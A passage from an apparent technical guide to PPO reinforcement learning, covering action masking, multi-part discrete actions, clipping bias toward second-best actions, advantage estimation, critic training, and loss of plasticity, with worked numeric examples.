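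A subtler mistake passes this test because the ratios still start at 1. The program samples with the mask but leaves it out of both the stored and the recomputed probabilities, so it computes the gradient for the unmasked policy instead of the masked one that chose the actions. Every success with a legal action then lowers the scores of the illegal ones. Since all states share the network's weights, this can also make those actions less likely in states where they are legal.

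Huang and Ontañón measured the effect in a small real-time strategy game in which PPO had to harvest resources. One part of each action picks a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions hold a unit that the agent can use, so a random pick is valid with probability 0.125 on a 4×4 map and about 0.003 on a 24×24 map. They compared masking with "naive" masking, which samples with the mask but computes the gradient without it, and with a penalty for invalid actions. They also tested agents without the mask after training with it. The results are averages over four seeds:

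| Map | Return, best penalty | Return, masking | Return, mask removed after training | Share of training needed, masking | Share of training needed, naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 9% | 12% |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 11% | 14% |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 11% | 31% |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 18% | 49% |

Penalties failed on every map except the smallest. Most of the penalised agents stopped choosing invalid units but hardly harvested anything, which suggests that they learned to avoid the penalty before they found the reward. Agents still learned the task with naive masking, though they needed more than twice as much training on the two largest maps. Removing the mask after training cut returns by more than half on those maps, so the mask has to stay in place when the agent is in use. The same technique can rule out skills that a high-level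 controller cannot currently start.

### Several choices at once

Many tasks require several choices at each step, such as which direction and which buttons to press on a game controller. Reinforcement learning libraries call this a *MultiDiscrete* action space. The network outputs a separate set of scores for each component of the action, and the program samples each component independently, so the probability of the whole action is the product of the components' probabilities.

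OpenAI Five, which played the battle game *Dota 2*, chose from four lists of 30, 4, 189 and 81 options. Giving every combination its own score would require 1,837,080 scores, while scoring each list separately requires only 304.

In return, the policy has to treat the components as independent once the state is known. Suppose a robot can choose a direction and a speed, and the two good combinations are left-slow and right-fast. A policy that gives each option a probability of 0.5 will pick a bad combination half the time. It cannot randomise between the two good pairs without sometimes picking a bad one. It can still learn to pick one good pair every time, so independence need not prevent a good final policy, but it makes exploration less efficient. Alternatively, the policy can choose the components in order, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. The ICLR Blog Track guide treats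 the best way to handle such dependence as an open question.

Multiplying probabilities also affects clipping, because the ratio for the whole action is the product of the components' ratios. If each of four components becomes 5% more likely, the combined ratio is 1.22, just outside the usual clip range. The product also includes components that had no effect. In the strategy game, every action includes an attack target, and its probability counts towards the ratio even when the unit is moving and the game ignores the target.

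### Discretising continuous actions

Softmax policies work well enough that some researchers now prefer them even for continuous actions. *RN-D* (Bian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaces PPO's Gaussian policy with one that divides the range of each motor command into 41 evenly spaced values, or bins, and scores each bin. A simulated humanoid with 17 commands needs 697 scores, and the commands are independent in the same way as MultiDiscrete components. *RN-D* also adds normalisation layers and residual connections to the policy network. Residual connections add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The objective and the critic are unchanged.

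The experiments covered five locomotion tasks, ten manipulation tasks with direct state readings and five with camera images, using five seeds each. RN-D had the best average result in all three groups and matched the best of the other versions in 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer steps. It was also the only version that reliably learned to stack one cube on another. The experiments used the default settings of existing PPO code, without retuning for each task. The gains also appeared with TRPO and Simple Policy Optimization.

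Part of the improvement comes from the better network, which also helped Gaussian policies on the tasks without images. To isolate the effect of the softmax, Bian and colleagues used the scores for the 41 bins only to compute an average command, which became the mean of a Gaussian. With this change, most of the gain disappeared. So the benefit comes mainly from learning with softmax probabilities, and the coarser grid of actions contributes little.

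Their explanation concerns noise in the gradient. Take a single decision where every action earns the same return $R$, so that the true gradient is zero and anything else is noise. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the gradient with respect to the mean is $R^2/\sigma^2$ per command. With $\sigma = 0.1$ that is $100R^2$. For a softmax policy, the variance with respect to the scores is

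$$R^2 \Big(1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2\Big)$$

which is always below $R^2$. A mean and a score are different quantities, so this comparison is loose, but measurements during training agreed with it, and the Gaussian policies' gradient variance was often orders of magnitude higher.

Performance was usually steady between 11 and 101 bins and got worse beyond that, with a sharp drop on the cube-stacking task. One likely reason is that the softmax does not account for which values are close together. When a command of 0.50 does well, the gradient lowers the scores of all other commands, including nearby ones such as 0.55.

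The variance formula also implies that the noise shrinks towards zero as the policy concentrates on one action. This helps stability if the action is the right one, but it also leaves the policy little chance of abandoning a bad one.

### Likely actions may gain more

Clipping can push a policy towards the second-best action. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no incentive to raise an action's probability further once it has grown by 20%. A probability of 0.6 can therefore rise by 0.12 in one update, but a probability of 0.2 can rise by only 0.04. This puts the rarer action at a disadvantage even when it is the better one.

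*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019), from the group behind Truly PPO, studies how PPO gets stuck on the second-best action in a problem with one state and three actions. The actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, and starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. In the paper's simplified model of PPO, the policy draws one action per round. If the reward is positive, that action's probability grows by 20%, and the other two each lose half of the increase. If the reward is negative, its probability shrinks by 20%, and the other two each gain half of the decrease.

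| Action drawn | Chance | New probability of best | New probability of second best | New probability of worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Second best | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Average | | **0.176** | **0.672** | **0.152** |

The best action's expected probability after one update is 0.2 + 0.008 − 0.036 + 0.004 = 0.176. The 0.008 comes from drawing the best action, the loss of 0.036 from drawing the second best, and the 0.004 from drawing the worst. According to the paper, the expected probability falls to about 0.001 after six updates.

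An action's probability matters twice here, because it determines both how often the policy draws the action and how far the action can then move. This is why squares appear in the paper's theorem. With $K$ actions, the best action's expected probability falls in every round if

$$K\,\pi_0(\text{best})^2 \;<\; \sum_{\text{other good}} \pi_0(a)^2 \;-\; \sum_{\text{bad}} \pi_0(a)^2$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, "good" actions have positive rewards and "bad" ones negative rewards. In the example, the left side is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the condition holds.

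### What a baseline changes

The model uses only the sign of the raw reward, so the second-best action, with a reward of 0.5, always counts as positive. Real PPO uses the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, here the policy's average reward. At the start, that average is 0.2 + 0.3 − 10 = −9.5, so the best action has an advantage of 10.5 and the second best has 10. Both are positive, as in the model.

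The picture changes once the worst action becomes rare. If the best action has probability $b$ and the worst has probability $w$, the advantage of the second best is

$$50.5\,w - 0.5\,b$$

This is negative when $w$ is less than 1/101 of $b$. With $b = 0.2$, the worst action's probability has to fall below about 0.002. Below that threshold, PPO with an accurate critic lowers the probability of the second-best action and raises that of the best. A critic that lags behind would delay this switch, because its value estimate would still account for the occasional −50, so a reward of 0.5 would be higher than the estimate.

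Drawing one action per round also exaggerates the problem. A rollout usually contains hundreds or thousands of actions, so with so few actions to choose from, both good ones would appear in every round. If their probabilities grew by the same factor, the best would stay a third as likely as the second best, and its probability would be about 0.25 by the time the worst action had vanished. The average reward would then be 0.625, the second best would have an advantage of −0.125, and PPO should then find the best action. So the bias in the theorem is real, but the example doesn't show that PPO with a good critic and a reasonable batch would fail here.

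Wang and colleagues also ran PPO on the same three actions, with random starting scores and ten seeds. PPO got stuck in three of the ten runs, whereas the plain policy gradient found the best action. This suggests that clipping itself does some harm, but there were only three failures, and the paper's PPO objective for this problem also uses the raw reward.

A baseline cannot help if the policy never samples the best action. A critic trained on the other actions will predict about 0.5, so the second-best action will have an advantage of about zero, and nothing will push the policy away from it.

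### One good action among a hundred

PPO is much more likely to get stuck on a second-best action when there are many actions to choose from. Hsu and colleagues tested a problem with a single state and 100 actions. Half of the actions had a reward of 0, one had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Each round used 512 samples, ten epochs, minibatches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1, which is high enough to make failures appear quickly. After 50 rounds, each policy gave the best action a probability of either at least 95% or at most 5%. Clipped PPO got stuck on second-best actions in about half of the 20 runs.

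Hsu and colleagues explain that when PPO samples only zero-reward and second-best actions, it raises the probability of the second-best ones as far as the clip range allows, which makes the best action less likely to appear in later rounds. If the policy starts out uniform, a minibatch of 32 has a 72% chance of missing the best action.

A baseline is not enough here. At a uniform start, the average reward is 0.255. The best action's advantage is 0.745, three times the 0.245 of each second-best action, but the clip range allows the probabilities of both to grow by the same 20% per round. If they all grow at this rate until the zero-reward actions are gone, the best action will have a probability of only 2%. The average reward will then be 0.51, which gives each second-best action an advantage of −0.01. Because this is much smaller than the noise of 0.1, about 46% of the samples from second-best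 actions will look better than average, and which action the policy settles on will be partly a matter of luck.

Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 helped, but clipped PPO still failed in three of 20 runs. PPO with a *reverse KL* penalty succeeded in all 20. This penalty uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$, with the new policy first, whereas TRPO's constraint has the old policy first. The difference between failing in half the runs and in none is convincing, but three failures in 20 compared with none could easily be chance.

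The penalty works better because it preserves the size of the advantage. If its weight is $\beta$ and the program knows every action's advantage $A(a)$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{A(a)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the best action's probability to that of each second-best action grows by a factor of about 1.65 every round, however rare the best action was at the start. When clipping holds both to the same 20% growth, this ratio does not change.

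But the penalty gives the policy no information about actions it has not tried. With 1,000 actions, the KL versions found the best action in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% for clipping. Standard benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because the Atari games have only 3 to 18 actions. A high-level controller that chooses among three subtasks is less at risk than one that chooses among hundreds.

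### Why a saturated policy escapes slowly

Once a softmax policy has put nearly all its probability on one action, it is *saturated*, and it changes slowly even without clipping. In a problem with a single state, the exact policy gradient for an action's score is

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

where $r(a)$ is the action's expected reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average. A rare action has a small gradient however good it is.

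*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 steps to escape from the second-best action. These runs used exact gradients, so neither noise nor clipping caused the delay. At the start of the slow run, the average reward is 0.149. The gradient for the best action's score is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, and for the second best it is 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376. The second-best action comes to dominate because it started with a higher probability. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the gradient for the best action's score is only about 0.1 multiplied by a tiny probability.

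Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) show in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the random noise in the updates also disappears, so it does little to free the policy. If the policy picks an action with probability 0.999, the gradient of that action's log-probability is only 0.001 with respect to its own score, and no larger in magnitude with respect to any other score, so even a large error in the advantage hardly moves the policy. They list several ways a policy can become saturated on a bad action, including a change in the environment after training, pretraining on a different task, and a run of noisy updates.

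All of these could happen to the delivery robot. Suppose it has learned to go right with probability 0.999 at some point in the corridor, and then the recipient moves to a door on the left. If going left has a probability of 0.001, the robot will try it about once in every thousand visits. When it does, clipping removes the gradient for going left once that probability has risen by 20%. Reaching a probability of 0.5 at that rate takes about 35 rounds, and the robot has to go left at least once in each. The actual number could be lower, because clipping doesn't strictly limit the change and the robot may also learn from neighbouring positions.

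Garg and colleagues propose a gradient estimate that updates only the score of the chosen action and leaves out the $-\pi(b)$ terms. It has the same average as the usual estimate when the baseline is exact, but its noise does not vanish, so a saturated policy wanders randomly until it starts trying other actions. A baseline that is too high also helps, because it makes the policy more uniform. They report that algorithms such as REINFORCE escape saturation much more reliably with this estimate. Averaging over large batches weakens the random wandering, which may limit the estimate's value for PPO.

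### Which remedies help

Starting with uniform probabilities is the simplest remedy, and the official code's small output weights already come close to it. Wang and colleagues' theorem never applies to a uniform start, because its condition would require more second-best actions than there are actions in total. Mei and colleagues proved that, with a uniform start, exact gradients and a single state, the best action's probability never falls below its starting value of $1/K$. They warn that a uniform start is not enough when the gradients are noisy, as they always are in PPO. It also does not help a policy that becomes saturated later.

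A more direct fix is to widen the clip range for rare actions. The method of Wang and colleagues, Trust Region-Guided PPO, sets a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence and works out how far each action's probability could move without exceeding it. For an action with old probability $p$, the upper and lower limits on the ratio are the two solutions $X$ of

$$(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-pX} - p\log X = \delta$$

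The range never becomes narrower than PPO's own. If $\delta$ is 0.033, which gives an action with probability 0.6 the usual upper limit of 1.2, the permitted probabilities after one update are:

| Old probability | PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Trust Region-Guided PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.47 to 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.0001 to 0.06 |

An action with probability 0.2 can now gain almost as much as one with probability 0.6. In the three-action problem, this version found the best action in almost every run. On four of six robot tasks, it reached a set score in about three fifths as many steps as PPO, with about 4% more computing time and a similar KL divergence. Looser clipping alone does not explain the improvement, since a clipping range of 0.6 for all actions failed on most of the tasks, much as it had in the Truly PPO experiments.

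But the robot tasks have continuous actions, so this is only indirect evidence for discrete choices. The last row of the table also shows that a rare action can become six times as likely after a lucky sample but about 75 times rarer after an unlucky one, and the policy may then never try it again. Some methods for language models avoid this by raising only the upper limit.

A KL penalty has the best direct evidence for long lists of actions, from the 100-action experiment. It takes a small code change but adds a coefficient to tune.

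The entropy bonus prevents saturation. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, the remaining error shrinks exponentially in the number of steps with the bonus, but only in proportion to one over that number without it. However, with the bonus, the policy converges to the best solution of a slightly different problem. With a single state and an entropy coefficient $\tau$, the probabilities end up proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$. For rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a coefficient of 0.1 gives the best action a probability of only 0.73. A coefficient of 0.01 makes the bias negligible, but it also does little to raise the probability of a rare action.

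The bonus also raises the probability of actions already known to be bad as readily as that of actions the policy has hardly tried. In the problem with the −50 reward, keeping the worst action at a probability of 1% lowers the average reward by about 0.5 per step, as much as always choosing the second-best action instead of the best. Reducing the coefficient during training is a natural compromise, though Mei and colleagues could prove only partial results for it.

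Larger batches make a rare action more likely to appear. An action with probability 0.001 has a 60% chance of being absent from 512 samples, but less than a 2% chance of being absent from 4,096. This works when there is only one state. In a larger environment the samples are spread over many states, and Hsu and colleagues point out that covering every action in every state would take a batch as large as the number of states times the number of actions. For a robot with 1,000 distinct states and 100 actions, that is at least 100,000 samples per round.

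## Estimating which choices were good: the critic and the advantage

The clipped objective multiplies every probability ratio by an estimated advantage. If the estimate has the wrong sign, PPO makes a good action rarer or a bad one more common. The estimate combines the rewards in the rollout with the critic's predictions, and the standard method is *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out GAE in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* and used it with TRPO. OpenAI's PPO code also uses it.

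### The one-step error

Before a step, the critic predicts a return of $V(s_t)$. After the step, the program has a reward and a new state, so it can make a better-informed prediction. The difference is the *one-step error*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A positive error means the step turned out better than predicted. If the critic's values were exactly right, the average error for an action would equal its advantage.

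Suppose the delivery robot is three steps from the end of an episode. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three states, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The episode ends after the third step, so no value follows it. The one-step errors are:

- $0 + 0.99 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.094$
- $0 + 0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.192$
- $1 + 0 - 0.8 = 0.200$

The first action gets little credit here because its one-step error includes only the immediate rise in predicted value. The program could instead use the full observed return, which gives the first action an advantage estimate of $0.99^2 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.480$. This estimate doesn't rely on the critic's predictions for later states, but it includes all the luck in later steps.

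### Averaging short and long estimates

Between these extremes are estimates that use two steps of real rewards, or three, before relying on the critic. GAE takes a weighted average of them all. Each estimate has $\lambda$ times the weight of the next shorter one, and the full-episode estimate takes whatever weight remains. For the robot's first action, with $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Steps of real reward | Estimate | Weight |
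|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.0500 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.0475 |
| 3 (full episode) | 0.480 | 0.9025 |
| Weighted average | **0.451** | |

The program does not need to compute each estimate separately. A $k$-step estimate is the discounted sum of the first $k$ one-step errors, since the predictions in between cancel out, and the weighted average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

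The program can therefore work backwards from the end, adding $\gamma\lambda = 0.9405$ times the next advantage to each one-step error. The third advantage is 0.200, the second is $0.192 + 0.9405 \times 0.200 = 0.380$, and the first is $0.094 + 0.9405 \times 0.380 = 0.451$.

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the one-step error, which has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the full return minus the critic's prediction, which is noisy but introduces no bias even if the critic is poor. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more data reduces noise but not bias.

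The discount factor $\gamma$ also trades bias against noise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate largely ignores effects more than about 100 steps away, even if the critic is perfect. A $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only where the critic is inaccurate, which probably explains why the best $\lambda$ is usually lower than the best $\gamma$. "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that values of $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.99 worked best for balancing a pole on a cart, and values between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated two-legged robot. Setting $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly.

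The best evidence for PPO itself comes from Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), who trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* GAE did better than using a fixed number of steps, and $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well on all five robots. OpenAI's code uses 0.95 for both robots and Atari games.

### How the critic learns

The critic learns by regression, reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target. According to the ICLR Blog Track guide, the official code uses the advantage plus the old prediction as the target. For the robot, the targets are 0.951, 0.980 and 1.000, so all three predictions should rise. The alternative targets are the observed discounted returns, 0.980, 0.990 and 1.000.

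Schulman and colleagues tried both and noticed no difference. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found one when they trained a language model on maths problems, using a variant of PPO's objective and a single reward at the end of each answer. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the critic soon predicted nearly all the variation in its targets, but training was still unstable. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so they were easy to match even when those predictions were wrong. Using the final reward as the target made training faster and more stable. In practice, it is better to judge a critic against observed returns than against targets that include its own predictions.

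They also found that the critic sometimes predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Squashing its output into that range made training stable in the same test. The delivery robot's critic could use the same fix, because its return also lies between 0 and 1.

Very large returns also make the critic's regression harder. High scores in Atari range from 10 in one game to 89 million in another, so the standard setup clips each reward to −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) instead had the critic predict a roughly logarithmic version of the return. This greatly improved PPO on Atari games with unclipped rewards, but made it slightly worse when rewards were clipped.

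PPO computes the advantages before it updates either network. If the critic were first trained to fit the rollout perfectly, every one-step error would be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from. But the stored advantages are out of date by the later epochs. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by recomputing them at the start of each epoch, so using a partly updated critic seems less harmful than using stale advantages.

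### Clipping the critic's loss

The official code also clips the critic's loss, which the 2017 paper does not mention. With a target of $y$, the loss for each sample is

$$\max\Big[(V_{\text{new}} - y)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_{\text{new}},\, V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

In the robot's first state, the old prediction is 0.5 and the target is 0.951, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once the prediction rises above 0.7, the clipped term is larger and constant, so the sample has no gradient. If the prediction falls instead, the unclipped term is larger and its gradient pushes the prediction back up.

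The idea resembles the trust region that Schulman and colleagues put on their critic to keep it from overfitting the latest batch, but here the limit is in units of return. If a delivery earned 100 instead of 1, the target would be about 45 above the old prediction, yet the sample would still lose its gradient once the prediction had risen by 0.2.

The evidence does not support clipping the critic's loss, known as value clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested every combination of four coding details on two simulated robots, tuning the learning rate for each. The researchers found that reward scaling, weight initialisation and a falling learning rate all mattered, but did not find the same for value clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping reduced performance at every threshold they tried. Both studies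 used continuous actions, but the critic's regression is the same for discrete ones, so leaving the clipping out is the better default.

### Rescaling the advantages

Before each gradient step, the official code subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Multiplying all rewards by 100 would then leave the policy's learning signal unchanged, so one learning rate can suit tasks with very different rewards. (*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how such rescaling affects PPO's sensitivity to its other settings, a topic for the section on defaults.)

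Subtracting the mean can reverse an advantage's sign. If the robot's three steps formed a whole minibatch, their advantages would become 1.02, 0.34 and −1.36, and the action that completed the delivery would count as bad. Real minibatches are larger, but *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) reports that the sign changes for over 5% of samples in discrete tasks and usually over 10% in simulated robot tasks.

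This is less harmful than it looks, because subtracting the same constant from every advantage leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, as with any baseline. But a minibatch mean is noisy. With 64 independent samples, its typical error is an eighth of the advantages' standard deviation. The sign of an advantage also determines which clipping threshold applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests that these noisy statistics are one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

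Results on the whole procedure are mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found little effect on their five robots, while Hsu and colleagues found that it helped on some robot tasks and hurt on others. The most relevant test for discrete choices is by Wijmans, Essa and Batra (2020), in *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget*. Their agent moved through scanned buildings towards a given point, choosing at each step to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop. The table shows scores out of 100 for success and short routes on one set of buildings, averaged over five runs, with a clip range of 0.2:

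| Camera | Small network, rescaled | Small network, raw | Larger network, rescaled | Larger network, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.0 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 37.9 |
| Colour and depth | 45.9 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 66.9 |

Rescaling severely hurt the performance of the small network with a colour camera and made little difference to the larger network's best scores. It also caused sudden drops in performance during training with both networks, from which the agents recovered. Wijmans and colleagues recommend leaving rescaling out.

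### Rare rewards

Rescaling is riskiest when rewards are rare. Suppose the robot makes no deliveries in a whole rollout, and the only advantages are critic errors of about 0.01 in either direction. Their standard deviation is also about 0.01, so dividing by it makes them about 1 in size. The policy then learns from these errors as strongly as it would from a rollout full of deliveries. The entropy bonus does not grow with them, so the errors can overwhelm it and stop exploration just when the robot most needs to explore.

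Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the paper on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. Their fix is to shrink large signals but never enlarge small ones. They divide the advantages by

$$\max(1, S)$$

where $S$ is a moving average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. The delivery robot's returns never span more than 1, so its critic errors would stay at 0.01.

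Sullivan and colleagues tried this scaling in PPO on 57 Atari games. It helped slightly when rewards were unclipped and hurt slightly when they were clipped. They found it worked best alongside PPO's usual rescaling, which still enlarges small advantages, so that combination does not test whether the scaling fixes the problem with rare rewards. The navigation results do not isolate the problem either, because that agent earned a reward for every step closer to its goal.

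The same thing happens near the end of successful training, when nearly every action is good and the true advantages approach zero. Qi and colleagues found that removing the rescaling there left the training reward about the same and improved scores on unseen problems, though the gains were modest on a larger set of problems. Leaving out the rescaling is the simplest fix, but the learning rate and entropy coefficient then have to suit the size of the rewards.

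### Time limits that look like endings

Many simulators stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere else. If the program treats this as a true ending, it counts all later reward as zero. Suppose a time limit stops the robot after the second of its three steps. The second one-step error becomes $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$ instead of 0.192, and the first advantage falls from 0.451 to −0.470. Both actions were good, but PPO would make them less likely. The critic is also trained on conflicting targets for the same state, depending on whether time ran out there.

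The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If it is, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. They tested this on a car stuck behind a queue, which has to choose between waiting and a risky overtaking move. PPO with this input learned when the risk was worth taking, while standard PPO settled on worse strategies that varied with the random seed. The delivery robot's battery is similar, because running out of charge is a true ending and the state includes the charge level.

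If the limit exists only for training, the program should add the discounted value of the last state to the final reward, a step called *bootstrapping*. In the example, this gives advantages of 0.275 and 0.192. The value must come from the state where the episode stopped, but code that runs many environments at once often resets them automatically and returns the first state of the next episode instead.

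With this fix, a simulated one-legged robot trained with PPO on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. PPO with the fix clearly outperformed standard PPO on this robot and on a two-legged one. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same fix for a four-legged robot, because a critic that is not given the remaining time cannot predict a time-out. But Andrychowicz and colleagues saw no difference on their five robots, probably because their 1,000-step time limit was long.

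Failing to distinguish true endings from time limits can cause severe errors when episodes are short. The fix takes little work, but the official PPO code does not include it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail, which is too strong as a general rule.

### Rollouts that stop before the reward

A rollout can also end mid-episode. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to collect segments much shorter than an episode and to use the critic's value for the last state in place of the rewards that follow. This works if the critic is accurate, but early in training it might predict 0 everywhere. The robot's three actions would then have advantages of 0.885, 0.941 and 1 if the rollout included the delivery, but the first two would have advantages of 0 if it stopped after the second step. The critic would have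 to learn the third state's value from later rollouts before the earlier actions could get any credit.

Longer segments reduce this dependence. Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated robots in parallel and found that PPO performed poorly when each contributed fewer than 25 consecutive steps per rollout. With the total data fixed, adding robots shortened each segment and eventually caused a sharp drop in performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw similar drops on some of their tasks. Short segments can still be worthwhile when simulation is fast. The ICLR Blog Track guide cites Brax, a robot simulator in which PPO trained a workable agent in a minute with 2,048 environments and segments of 20 steps.

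Longer segments may not be enough if $\lambda$ stays the same. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9405$, a one-step error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.002, so a distant reward still reaches early actions mainly through the critic. Qi and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ to the length $L$ of each episode:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.4L}$$

With no discounting, the final one-step error then has a weight of about 0.08 in the first action's advantage, however long the episode is. In their small maths test, the policy learned faster with this setting than with $\lambda = 1$, and its performance on unseen problems declined less than with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.99.

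## Reusing data, and why long training can end in collapse

After estimating advantages, PPO trains on the same rollout several times before collecting new data. In the standard Atari setup, eight copies of the game run for 128 steps each, and PPO splits the resulting 1,024 steps into four minibatches. Each epoch gives four gradient steps, so the usual four epochs give 16. With only one epoch per rollout, 16 gradient steps would require four times as much play. Reusing data matters most when experience is slow to collect, as it would be for a real delivery robot.

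Within a round, reusing data makes the ratios drift from 1 and the advantages go stale. A slower problem develops over a long run, because the network has to fit a series of different datasets. As the robot improves, it spends its time in different states, which changes the network's inputs, and its returns rise, which changes the critic's targets. Each extra epoch fits the network more closely to data that the next rollout will replace. A network that trains on changing data can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*.

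### Features that lose their variety

Researchers first studied this decline in methods that learn action values, such as deep Q-learning. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, looked for it in PPO. They trained agents on six Atari games with discrete actions and on four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting and the usual small networks, which have no normalisation layers. They varied the number of epochs to control how closely the network fitted each rollout.

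Their main measure was *feature rank*. The features of a state are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which are 512 numbers in the Atari network. If we stack the features of every state in a rollout into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the rank is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{512} \sigma_j^2} > 0.99$$

The rank is roughly the number of independent ways in which the features differ from state to state. When the rank is 1, the features of all states lie almost on a single line, which gives the output layer very little information to distinguish the states.

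| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per rollout | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Epochs compared | 4, 6, 8 | 10, 15, 20 |
| Length of training | 100 million frames | 5 million steps |
| Feature rank fell | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 cases (each robot with two activation functions) |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 robots |

The *pre-activations*, the values that enter the last hidden layer's activation function, grew in every game and robot task. In the runs that collapsed, the policy's rank and its returns fell together. More epochs made the collapse happen sooner, but on two games, Phoenix and Name This Game, PPO also collapsed with the standard four epochs when training ran for longer, up to 200 million steps on Phoenix. Changing the clip range had no consistent effect on when the collapse happened.

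Moalla and colleagues reproduced the collapse in CleanRL, a separate and widely used PPO codebase, so a bug in their own program is unlikely to explain it. The critic does not seem to be the cause either, at least on Phoenix, where its rank was still high when the policy collapsed. However, they kept the learning rate constant. Many PPO programs lower it towards zero during training, and such runs may be less at risk.

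### High entropy, but the same in every state

The policies that collapsed in the Atari runs had high entropy. When a policy stops learning, people usually suspect the opposite problem, *entropy collapse*, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on a few actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, treats falling entropy as an early warning of entropy collapse.

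This happened because almost all the neurons in the last hidden layer had died. These networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron whose input is negative in every state always outputs zero. If all 512 neurons do this, the scores depend only on the output layer's constant terms, which are the same for every state. The delivery robot might then go left, go right or wait with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 wherever it is, with or without a parcel. The entropy of that policy is 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10, so a programmer who monitored only entropy would conclude that the robot was exploring well. The entropy bonus cannot repair this policy, because it rewards the spread that the policy already has.

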